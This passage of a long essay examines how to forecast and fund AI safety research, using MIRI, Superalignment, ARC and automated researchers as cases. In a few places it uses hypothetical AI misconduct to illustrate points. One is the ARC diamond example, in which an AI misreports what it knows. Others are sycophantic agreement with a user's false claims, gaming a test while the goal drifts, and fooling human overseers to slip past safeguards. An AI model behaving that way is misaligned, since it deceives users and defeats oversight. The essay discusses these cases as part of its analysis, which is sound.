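| Its members say they are confident | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 15% |

The members' confidence hardly matters, because groups that fail are nearly always confident too. People tend to forget the third column. To fill it in, a forecaster needs information about groups that failed, which a list of famous successes doesn't include.

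The ratios are guesses, so other values are worth trying. If the ratio for the track record is between 2 and 8, and the ratio for the jury's verdict is between 1 and 3, the group's chance is between 4 and 33 percent. The calculation also shows how much evidence a bold claim needs. To get from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to the 10 percent that Shulman used for "medium", the ratios have to multiply to about 111. Two pieces of evidence as strong as the track record in the table would multiply to 16.

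The most dangerous mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the group's earlier solution also won a prize, earned a warm letter from a famous mathematician and persuaded a foundation to fund the group. The prize, the letter and the funding mostly repeat the evidence that the solution already provided. Someone who gives each of the four a likelihood ratio of 4 will raise the group's chance from 2 to 84 percent, when the right answer is not much more than 7.5 percent.

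To avoid this, the forecaster should compare only groups with the same record so far, and ask how much more common each new item is among those that succeeded than among those that failed. If a jury knows whose work it is reading, it may just be rewarding the earlier solution, and its verdict should then get a ratio close to 1. This is the best argument for keeping the jury blind. The same mistake can occur in the base rate. If the forecaster calculated the 2 percent from groups that had all solved a similar problem before, it already includes the track record, and the first ratio in the table should also be 1.

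## How forecasts for safety research programmes turned out

The last example used invented likelihood ratios because nobody has followed enough safety research programmes to measure them. But a few programmes have both a forecast and some kind of outcome. MIRI's programme has one of the longest histories, and outsiders gave numerical estimates of its chances partway through.

### MIRI's theory of agents

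MIRI switched to full-time technical research in 2013, the year of the argument about its "medium" chances. Its main programme, agent foundations, looked for a theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* proposes foundational research that people could make progress on at once and that would make aligned systems easier to develop later, which is a more modest aim than building a Friendly AI.

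Much of the work was called "highly reliable agent design". One topic was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that take too much computation to work out. Before anyone calculates the trillionth digit of pi, it seems sensible to give each possible digit a 10 percent chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit already follows from the definition of pi. Another topic was how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself, which includes the problem of the self-rewriting program.

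In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Olah) reviewed the four that were written up as papers between them, and seven professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, who handled AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

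Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the programme had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This was a rough version of the test Shulman had proposed. However, Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to leave out older collaborations with Christiano, so the five results may not have been MIRI's best.

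MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. For example, if the chance of unimpressed reviewers was 80 percent with substantial progress and 95 percent without it, a donor who began at 50 percent confidence that MIRI had made substantial progress should lower that only to 46 percent after seeing that the reviewers were unimpressed.

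The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if somebody developed transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. (Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and nobody writes down the rules the networks end up using.) The 20 years run until 2036, but deep learning has produced all the leading AI systems since 2016, so that condition now looks much more likely to hold.

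In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its strong reservations, and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. The size of this grant makes Open Philanthropy look more optimistic about the research than it was, because its reasons also included MIRI's early work in explaining the problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. In 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

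### Dewey's 10 percent

A year later, Dewey (2017) published probabilities in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He estimated that if the research reached a high level of maturity and other people did relatively little alignment research, it would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI around the time anyone could build advanced AI. If other people did a reasonable amount, he put the chance at around 10 percent, and he used this figure for decisions.

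He had three main doubts. The theory might not describe the first advanced AI systems, since he knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, even among those who cared about the problem. He also thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of, and that this would leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

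Dewey raised a good objection to his own second doubt. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, but few professional philosophers supported that work either, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. The same causes could explain the lack of support among AI researchers, though he thought this was less likely because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them.

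Soares replied that he expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure, as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had helped engineers. He said MIRI wasn't trying to prevent one particular failure with each theorem. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. The decision seemed small, but it was still causing security holes decades later.

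Another commenter thought Christiano's approach, which had strongly influenced Dewey, might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was also more concrete, and therefore easier to criticise. The commenter's worry applies to any comparison of an old programme with a new one. After ten years of work, researchers will usually have found some discouraging problems, and a new programme may have just as many that nobody has found yet.

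Dewey's doubt about the form of advanced AI has held up well. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and from people's feedback, although they also learn from whether their answers work, which is less like what he had in mind. Nobody can yet say whether his 10 percent was too high or too low, because it was the chance that the research would help significantly if it reached maturity, which it hasn't. If the chance of reaching maturity was 20 percent, his estimate implied only a 2 percent chance that the work would mature and then help significantly.

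### MIRI's own verdicts

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to new research directions that involved much more engineering, while continuing some work on agent foundations. Part of the new work aimed to find a practical foundation for AI systems that would be easier to align than those built with standard machine learning. MIRI kept most of the new work private. In a 2019 question-and-answer session, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris warned readers that he couldn't answer many questions about it.

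The first public verdict came in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), where Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year earlier MIRI had reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. People who had refused to credit the secret work with breakthroughs they couldn't see were right in this case.

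Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Only inherent difficulty would be a strong reason for a forecaster to lower the odds for every group. If MIRI carried the project out badly, another group could still succeed with the same idea. If the theory was wrong, a better group could succeed, but only with a different theory.

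MIRI's researchers were still pursuing agent foundations, so this was not a verdict on that work. In the same update, MIRI highlighted two new pieces of theory, one on how to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings and the other on how to reason when the truth is not among the possibilities one has considered. In 2022, Rice and Manheim, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called highly reliable agent design one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

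In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that research on aligning smarter-than-human AI, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was probably necessary. He thought it very unlikely that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore made policy and public communication its main priorities, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

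That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. It praised their work, but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so fast. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he hadn't yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision about the team's future, and then on applying for grants and jobs.

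MIRI therefore gave up on agent foundations mostly because of the deadline. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. A programme with a 1 percent chance of success each year would have a 26 percent chance of succeeding within 30 years, but only an 8.6 percent chance within nine. An earlier deadline can thus cut a forecast by two-thirds even if researchers have learned nothing discouraging about the mathematics.

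MIRI's record depends on which of the four meanings of success we use. Reviewers recognised some progress, and one thought few computer scientists could have done the work in the paper they reviewed. MIRI didn't find a full solution, and its leaders no longer expected one in time. Its counterfactual contribution is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy credited it with publicising and sharpening the alignment problem when very few others paid attention to it, and with inspiring other researchers. Counting only solved problems would leave out that contribution, as well as any harm MIRI did by making mainstream researchers more dismissive, which Open Philanthropy also worried about.

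### Superalignment's four years

OpenAI's Superalignment team was much better placed than MIRI to get money and computing power, and it had an unusually clear deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced that the team would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

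The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more powerful systems. It would also look for ways to supervise answers that people couldn't check. It would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods could detect what was wrong with them.

OpenAI gave no probability of success. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, but it was optimistic. It also said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This is a better test than a company's own announcement, though OpenAI didn't say how many people would have to agree, or which ones.

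People raised several doubts at the time. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, said the plan was to build AGI in four years and then tell it to solve alignment. An AI that matches a person at alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so the team might need to align a dangerous system before it had the help it was counting on. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected OpenAI's culture to push the team towards work with immediate commercial value. Leike answered that some of the work would have such value but most of it probably wouldn't.

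Yudkowsky asked how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said he would look at progress on separate parts of the research plan, how well aligning GPT-5 went, and how quickly the technology was developing. One critic objected that techniques could work on GPT-5 and still fail on a much more capable system. This is a serious problem for an interim forecast, because the available evidence comes from systems where the hard part of the problem may not have appeared yet.

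OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than eleven months into its planned four years, after both leaders had left. Leike said it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. One said nobody had explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

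Outsiders also made forecasts. When OpenAI announced the team, NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether the company would announce success by the end of June 2027. The forecast was 1 percent in September 2025 and still 1 percent in June 2026, with 218 people taking part. By then the forecasters knew that the team no longer existed, so their forecast doesn't measure the team's chance in July 2023. The question also covers only an announcement, which OpenAI could make without convincing anyone else.

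A separate prediction market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, had a lower bar and a deadline of January 2027. Its creator resolved it as "no" well before the deadline. The creator had admitted that "significant breakthrough" was subjective and had promised not to bet on the question.

Superalignment failed as an organisation, and its deadline will almost certainly pass without a solution. Its failure is weak evidence about whether the problem was solvable in four years, because the team had less than a quarter of the time and far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. It is stronger evidence about how likely a company is to keep such a promise. A forecaster needs both estimates to judge whether a group will succeed. If a team has a 30 percent chance of success with full support, none without it, and a 40 percent chance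 of keeping that support, its overall chance is 12 percent.

### Programmes without an outcome

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC's theory programme began with the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, a thief might steal a diamond that an AI is guarding and stick a photograph of it over the security camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that matched the camera picture, it may have learned to say that the diamond is still there.

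ARC's researchers proposed training methods and looked for any plausible situation in which each would fail. If they found one, they changed the method or gave it up. They later worked on ways to estimate how a neural network will behave from its internal structure, without a complete proof. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, but ARC continued the programme.

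ARC has reported progress but not a full solution. Its problem, like the open conjectures in the AI Impacts study, counts as unsolved after about five years, but the programme hasn't yet failed.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, shows another way a programme can go without a clear outcome. Many researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, turned from that goal to more specific safety problems, using whatever methods helped and checking them on measurable tasks. Other researchers, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, defended the original goal because they thought a deep understanding of networks was still possible and would be more likely to remain useful as AI systems changed.

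DeepMind's decision is evidence that some well-informed people had come to think full reverse-engineering less likely, or at least less likely to happen soon enough, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible. The decision also makes the team's later record hard to compare with its earlier one. A team with a 2 percent chance of explaining a whole network might have an 80 percent chance of building a useful test for one kind of deception. If it switches goals and succeeds, its record improves even though nobody is closer to explaining the whole network.

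Practical work can also do harm. Richard Ngo argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that a broader movement he called "pragmatic alignment" had helped the three leading AGI companies advance AI capabilities in the name of safety. If he is right, a project could meet all its safety targets and still leave the world worse off than if it had never happened. His argument is about alignment research at these companies in general, so it doesn't by itself show that DeepMind's change of direction was a mistake.

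### Ten targets and ten successes

The most encouraging result came in August 2026, when Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the AI model failures they were assigned. Superalignment had hoped to use AI for alignment research, so this is good evidence that part of its plan was realistic.

After ten successes in ten attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92 percent chance of success on the next target. That estimate is reasonable only if the new target is similar to the first ten. Even for similar targets, the true rate could be lower, because researchers who succeed three times in four have about a 6 percent chance of ten successes in a row.

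We can't use the 92 percent figure for a foundational problem, because somebody has already done much of the work by the time a failure becomes a target. Suppose that in 20 percent of test conversations, a model gives in to a user who insists on a false claim. An automated researcher can try a hundred changes to the training, measure the rate after each one, and keep the best. If the rate also falls to 2 percent in new conversations, the researcher has clearly mitigated the failure. But it didn't have to decide what counts as giving in, or whether this was the right thing to measure.

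For the self-rewriting program, those decisions are a large part of the problem. People have not agreed on how to measure whether a program has kept its goal after a thousand rewrites. An automated researcher could improve the score on any test people wrote, but might do so by finding versions of the program that pass the test but have a different goal.

Mitigation also reduces failures without eliminating them, whereas some safety problems require a solution that holds in conditions nobody has tested. If a failure rate falls from 20 percent to 2 percent but the company then holds a hundred times as many conversations, the number of failures rises tenfold. Something similar may be happening across the field. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.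 It also lists robustness against deliberate attacks among the unsolved problems.

Even so, ten successes out of ten should raise a forecaster's odds for problems that people can turn into measurable targets. There may be more such problems than anyone expected in 2013. A forecaster who claims that a particular foundational problem is one of them should be able to say what the measure is and why a good score would mean that the problem was solved.

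### How much one failure can tell us

The table lists the programmes with what people forecast and what happened.

| Programme | Aim | Forecast or deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations, from 2013 | A theory of reliable reasoning and decisions | "Medium" for MIRI's whole mission; from Dewey, 10% that a mature theory would help | Some theorems; the team left in 2024 | Open Philanthropy's reviewers, then MIRI |
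| MIRI's new directions, 2017–2020 | A new foundation for AI that people can align | Hope, but MIRI published few details | "Largely failed" | MIRI |
| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | Four years; "optimistic" | Disbanded in its first year | OpenAI, by ending it |
| ARC's theory work, from 2021 | Getting AI to report what it knows | Open-ended | Still running | No overall verdict |
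| Automated researchers, 2026 | Mitigating ten chosen failures | Ten set targets | All ten mitigated | Chen and colleagues |

The lack of foundational solutions from three finished attempts doesn't show that the hopeful forecasts were wrong. Dewey's figure depended on a condition that MIRI's work never met, and OpenAI published no number. The closest thing to a testable probability is the 10 percent that Shulman used for "medium", and one failure is hardly any evidence against a 10 percent forecast.

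Suppose a hopeful forecaster gives a programme a 10 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 1 percent. An onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. The programme then fails, which the hopeful forecaster expected with 90 percent probability and the sceptic with 99 percent. By Bayes' rule:

P(hopeful forecaster is right, given the failure) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 48%

The onlooker's confidence in the hopeful forecaster falls from 50 to 48 percent. It would take 31 failures in a row to bring it below 5 percent, if the programmes were independent and each forecaster gave the same probability for every one. The next table shows how much more a failure lowers this confidence when the hopeful forecast is higher. The sceptic's forecast is 1 percent in every row.

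| Hopeful forecast | Confidence in it after one failure | After five failures | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 38% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 3% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | Below 0.01% | 99% |

A single success would do far more to settle the argument than a single failure. The record therefore can't show whether MIRI's supporters were right to say 10 percent in 2013. Someone who gives every project a 10 percent chance can see projects fail for years before anyone has good grounds to criticise the forecasts. If OpenAI's optimism meant something like 70 percent, a failure would count heavily against that forecast, but only if the attempt had been fair.

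Programmes often end for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Suppose the hopeful forecaster gives a fully supported programme a 70 percent chance of success, and both forecasters agree there is a 40 percent chance that it will lose its money or staff before finishing. If the onlooker learns only that the programme produced no solution, their confidence in the hopeful forecaster falls from 50 to 37 percent. With guaranteed support, the same failure would have reduced it to 23 percent. If the onlooker also learns that the programme lost its support for unrelated reasons, their confidence should stay at 50 percent. The reasons are seldom completely unrelated, since a company would probably be more reluctant to cut a team that was close to a solution.

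The cases are also a poor sample, because they come from a few organisations whose members write a great deal in public and leave out smaller groups that gave up without announcing it. MIRI's two programmes shared leaders and many assumptions, so their failures aren't independent. The people who judged the results also had a stake in them. MIRI had little to gain by saying that its work had largely failed, which makes that statement more believable than a claim of success. But its leaders were unusually pessimistic about nearly everyone else's research, which may have made them quick to give up on their own.

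Research groups could make their forecasts much easier to test by predicting smaller results. Suppose a group gives itself an even chance of reaching each of ten independent milestones within three years, while a sceptic puts each chance at 20 percent. If the group reaches five, someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should be about 90 percent confident in the group's. If it reaches only one, that confidence should fall to about 4 percent. People could therefore learn within three years whether the group judges its own work well, though not whether it will solve the whole problem.

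## Deciding what to support and how to judge finished research

Even a well-tested forecast doesn't settle what a donor should fund, because an unlikely solution to a very important problem can be worth more than a likely solution to a minor one. Importance therefore belongs in the decision, even though it shouldn't change the forecast. The usual method is to multiply it by the chance of each step that has to go right:

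expected value = importance × P(the group finds a solution) × P(developers use it in time, if the group finds it) × P(nobody else would have supplied one, if developers use it)

Importance here means how much better the world would be with an adequate solution in use than without one. The three chances are for the same steps as in the example of the four mathematicians.

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects that cost the same. Project A looks for a way to guarantee that a self-rewriting program keeps its goal. Project B tries to stop chatbots from agreeing with users' false claims. The donor thinks a solution to A would matter ten times as much as a solution to B.

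| Project | Importance | Group finds a solution | Developers use it in time | Nobody else would have supplied one | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.0030 |
| B | 0.1 | 20% | 80% | 10% | 0.0016 |
| A, with half the chance of a solution | 1 | 1% | 30% | 50% | 0.0015 |

Project A scores nearly twice as high as Project B. A is ten times as important, but B is ten times as likely to produce a solution, so those two factors cancel. The difference comes from the other two chances, which multiply to 15 percent for A and 8 percent for B. B's figure is lower because AI companies have strong reasons to fix their chatbots without anyone's help. Two donors who argued only about importance and feasibility would miss this difference.

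B wins narrowly if A's chance of a solution is 1 percent instead of 2, and it also wins if A costs twice as much. Nobody can estimate the chance of solving a foundational problem to within a factor of two, so a donor shouldn't treat the ranking as settled. It would be better to spend a little time on whichever input is least certain and easiest to check, which here might be whether other teams are already working on A.

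### When somebody else would find the answer later

This formula assigns no value to a group's solution if another team would have found it later. Cotton-Barratt thought people would probably solve most solvable problems eventually, so extra work would mainly bring solutions forward. That can still be valuable. For example, a vaccine that arrives a year early gives people an extra year of protection.

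He turned this idea into a formula for rough estimates. If the world spends R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/R years. After allowing for growing budgets and for the chance that nobody succeeds, Cotton-Barratt got:

benefit per extra dollar ≈ (B × p) / (R × ln(y/z))

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, z is the total spent so far, and p is the chance that somebody succeeds before the total reaches y. For fusion power he guessed a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, yearly spending of $5 billion, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. Those guesses give about $22 of benefit per dollar. He meant the estimate as an illustration and wanted better numbers before anyone acted on it.

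The same reasoning makes Project B look somewhat better. Suppose the fix stays useful for twenty years, and any other team that would have fixed the chatbots anyway would have done so a year later. The group then deserves a twentieth of the credit in those cases. The last factor rises from 10 to 14.5 percent, and B's expected value rises from 0.0016 to 0.0023, still below A's 0.0030.

When a problem has a deadline, solving it earlier matters only if the dangerous system would otherwise have arrived before the solution. If developers have a 4 percent chance of releasing such a system in any given year, having a safety method one year sooner is worth about 4 percent of the method's full importance. A donor who expects the danger within a few years should therefore value speed much more than one who expects it in fifty years.

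### Whether importance should dominate

Some people argue that importance should count for more than the other factors, because it varies more. Thomas Kwa gave a careful version of this argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He used a common framework that splits the benefit of an extra dollar into three parts:

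benefit per dollar = (benefit / share of problem solved) × (share solved / percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort / extra dollar)

Causes can be compared by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Kwa imagined a conversation in which Amy says that one cause is 300 times larger than another, and Bernard answers that it might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thought Bernard was claiming far more than he realised.

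Kwa's argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem. His baseline is a problem that one doubling has a 10 percent chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1 percent chance per doubling, so people would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to get a 10 percent chance. He thought almost any problem with a possible solution is easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, he expected humanity to have much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people seldom find an important, neglected problem that easy. Most problems worth considering therefore have between a 1 and 100 percent chance of being solved per doubling.

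The careers charity 80,000 Hours scores causes on a scale where importance can differ by a factor of 100 million. If that is roughly right, a donor comparing whole causes should rarely let a guess about tractability outweigh a large difference in importance.

The chance of a solution in the first formula still matters, though, because it depends on neglectedness as well as tractability. For example, two problems might each need up to 1,000,000 researcher-years, but one has received 100 so far and the other 100,000. In the log-uniform model, the crowded problem is four times as tractable, meaning that doubling the effort is four times as likely to solve it. Yet a group that adds 100 researcher-years is more than 170 times as likely to solve the neglected one.

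A hundredfold range is also wider than the range among projects that a funder of safety research usually chooses between. Malaria kills about a thousand times as many people as the nerve disease ALS, but two projects that both aim to make advanced AI safer may differ in importance by a factor of only five or ten. When importance varies less than the other factors, it can't dominate the choice between projects.

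Kwa listed several exceptions. Some problems have linear returns, such as a pile of rubbish that workers haul away one load at a time. Others may have no solution or no plan of attack. A commenter on his post added that logarithmic returns are an assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, doubling funding from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Another commenter had looked for ways to help people adapt to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund, which meant that extreme neglect had made the problem less tractable.

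These exceptions matter most for the problems in dispute here. Another reader of Kwa's post quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had said that the institute saw no promising approach to the core problem of AI risk. If that is right, the core problem falls outside Kwa's range, and a donor can't assume that doubling the effort would give even a 1 percent chance.

Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion by splitting tractability into three factors: the chance that anyone ever succeeds, a term for how far away success might be, and a correction for whether success is plausible yet. The second factor is 1/ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and y is the upper limit on the effort needed. Large errors in y do little harm, because the factor falls only sixfold if y is a million times z instead of ten times. Either of the other two factors can reduce tractability to almost nothing. The first does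 so for a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, and the third for sending people to other stars, which is certainly not possible soon. A donor can therefore give importance heavy weight once there is good reason to think that a problem has a solution and that somebody could find it with the effort available.

Finally, the size of a problem depends on where people draw its boundaries. One commenter imagined a researcher who will solve alignment after twenty years of work. The researcher's work today could then be described as "solve alignment" or as "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow", and the first sounds vastly more important but much less tractable. A donor can use either description, as long as they use the same one to estimate both importance and the chance of success. It would be a mistake to multiply the importance of solving alignment by the chance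 of finishing the part due tomorrow.

### How small a chance is worth funding

As Shulman argued in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a charity can deserve funding with far less than a 10 percent chance of making the decisive difference. His examples included malaria laboratories; political activists, most of whom never swing an election; and nuclear nonproliferation efforts, most of which will not avert a war.

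The threshold could be very low, judging by his figures for asteroids, where over $100 million was spent on a yearly risk of about 1 in 100 million. If that money had removed the risk completely for a century, it would have bought a reduction of 1 in a million. At the same price, a research group that costs $10 million would only have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million.

Supporters of nearly every serious safety project could claim that it passes that test, so the test is useless for choosing between projects. Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because governments may have overpaid for asteroid tracking, and nobody can tell a benefit of 1 in 10 million from a harm of the same size. A commenter on Kwa's post recalled Muehlhauser saying that almost every AI governance project he looked into was as likely to do harm as good. If technical projects were anything like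 that, whether a project helps or harms would matter much more than the size of its effect. Shulman's point is still a good answer to anyone who rejects a project only because it will probably fail, but it doesn't show that the project is the best use of the money, and he didn't claim that it did.

### Attacking the hardest part

Yudkowsky's rule was to attack the hardest part of the problem without estimating the odds. He also rejected any course of action that relied on someone else performing a miracle. For example, he called it a "complete Hail Mary pass" to work on defences against engineered diseases and hope that somebody else would handle AI.

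Yudkowsky distrusted estimates because, in his experience, plans changed, the slow parts were not the ones he had expected, and success came by routes that nobody had foreseen. People found those routes only because they were already working on the hardest part. He imagined a future argument in which MIRI had succeeded and Shulman pointed out that the 2013 plan had failed, as Shulman had predicted. Yudkowsky would answer that he had found the successful plan only by staying with the problem, and that this too was foreseeable.

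This justifies raising an estimate but not going without one. If a group's stated plan has a 1 percent chance of working and its members have a 4 percent chance of finding another route along the way, a donor should use about 5 percent. People who work on other things also find unexpected opportunities, so the donor should raise the estimates for them too. Yudkowsky himself compared options when he had to. He supported diverting some money from MIRI to the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, partly because it demonstrably brought more resources to Friendly AI.

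His policy does follow from the arithmetic in some cases. Suppose a solution needs five parts, and a field has a 90 percent chance of finishing each of four parts and a 5 percent chance of finishing the last. The chance of a full solution is 3.3 percent. Raising the last part's chance by five points doubles that chance, while raising an easy part's chance by five points adds less than 0.2 points to it.

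But the same amount of work may not add five points in both places. In this example, work on the hardest part is better only if it raises that part's chance by at least 0.28 points for every five it could have added to an easy part. A group with any real idea for the hardest part may well achieve so small a gain, but a group with none won't, however important that part is. So the policy is reasonable for someone who has a way to attack the hardest part, as Yudkowsky thought he did, but a donor can't use it to decide whether to believe him.

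### Why easy output attracts funding

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field mostly avoids the hardest part. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He described two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows, the problem that ARC began with. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their claims. He has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work reduces the danger.

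Repeated across a field, choices like these can leave few people working on hard problems, even if no funder prefers easy ones. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. After the first grant, 10 percent of those on hard problems and 80 percent of those on easy ones have results to show, and funders renew only the grants of those who do. That leaves 5 people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After a second round with the same odds, there are about 32 people on easy problems and probably nobody on hard ones.

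Wentworth also thought that many researchers flinch when they first encounter the hard part of the problem, then find a reason to work on something easier. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he said tend to see how to start on the hard part, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He admitted that he was speculating about what other researchers were thinking. He also assumed that most of the field works on the wrong things, and conceded that his account of selection would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones.

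AI safety could advance without one central problem, as many fields do. Medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess have all improved through many small changes that mostly work independently. Ten independent gains of 10 percent each multiply to a 2.6-fold improvement. Similarly, if ten safeguards each catch half of the dangerous actions that got past the others, about one in a thousand gets through. A funder who expects safety to work like this should be happy to support Bob.

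Someone who agrees with Wentworth can reply that people in those fields had already solved the central problem and had only small improvements left to make. The ten safeguards might also share a weakness. If they all depend on a person recognising a bad answer, an AI that can fool that person will get past all ten. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety methods fail independently. Researchers can partly test this on current systems by checking whether an attack that defeats one safeguard also tends to defeat the others, though later systems may behave differently.

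### Judging finished research

Alice's funders have to decide what her months of work were worth, which depends on what she found. Whether they were right to fund her is a separate question, because it depends on what they could have known when they made the decision.

If the donor's estimates were right, funding A was the better choice, even though 98 times in 100 the group won't find a solution. A donor who funds 50 independent projects of this kind, and judges every one perfectly, still has a 36 percent chance of seeing no solution at all. A donor who supports a group with no plan may get lucky, but that's no reason for other donors to copy the decision.

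Donors can excuse any failed grant, however foolish, by saying that the odds were always low. To prevent this, they can write down their estimates and reasons before the work starts. Others can then check the reasons later, even if the result was mostly luck. Yudkowsky was strict with himself and wrote that if he failed, he shouldn't be making excuses in advance beyond "Oops". That is admirable, but it would be a poor rule for donors, who learn more from a failure if somebody explains it.

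An unsuccessful project can still produce something valuable. Shulman noted that astronomers tracking asteroids were always far more likely to find that the Earth was safe than to find an asteroid that a space mission had to stop. The survey was worth doing because either answer was useful. In research, a failure is useful when it saves other people work. Suppose a group spends 40 researcher-years and proves that an approach can't succeed. If three other groups were each about to spend 40 researcher-years on the same approach, the proof saves them 120. If the group reports only that it ran out of time, the others will probably try anyway. Alice's explanation of why her problem is hard could therefore be worth more than Bob's results, but only if she writes it down.

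When a project ends, people can see whether the group found a solution, so the chance of finding one no longer belongs in the formula. If A succeeds, its result has an expected value of 1 × 30% × 50%, or 0.15. If B succeeds, the figure is 0.008. A's success would be worth about nineteen times as much as B's, and it would be wrong to mark it down because success had seemed unlikely. If A fails and teaches nobody anything, its result is worth nothing, however important the problem is.

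A paper on an important problem can have an unimportant result, but people are often tempted to value the paper for its problem. A paper about preventing human extinction sounds more valuable than one about a bug in a chatbot, even if the first proves a small lemma that nobody will use and the second leads every company to change its training. The US National Institutes of Health's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) warns reviewers about this and defines importance as that of the proposed research, not of its field or the disease. The same rule works for finished papers. A reader can ask what anybody should now do or believe differently because of the result, and how much that change matters.

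### How funders separate importance from feasibility

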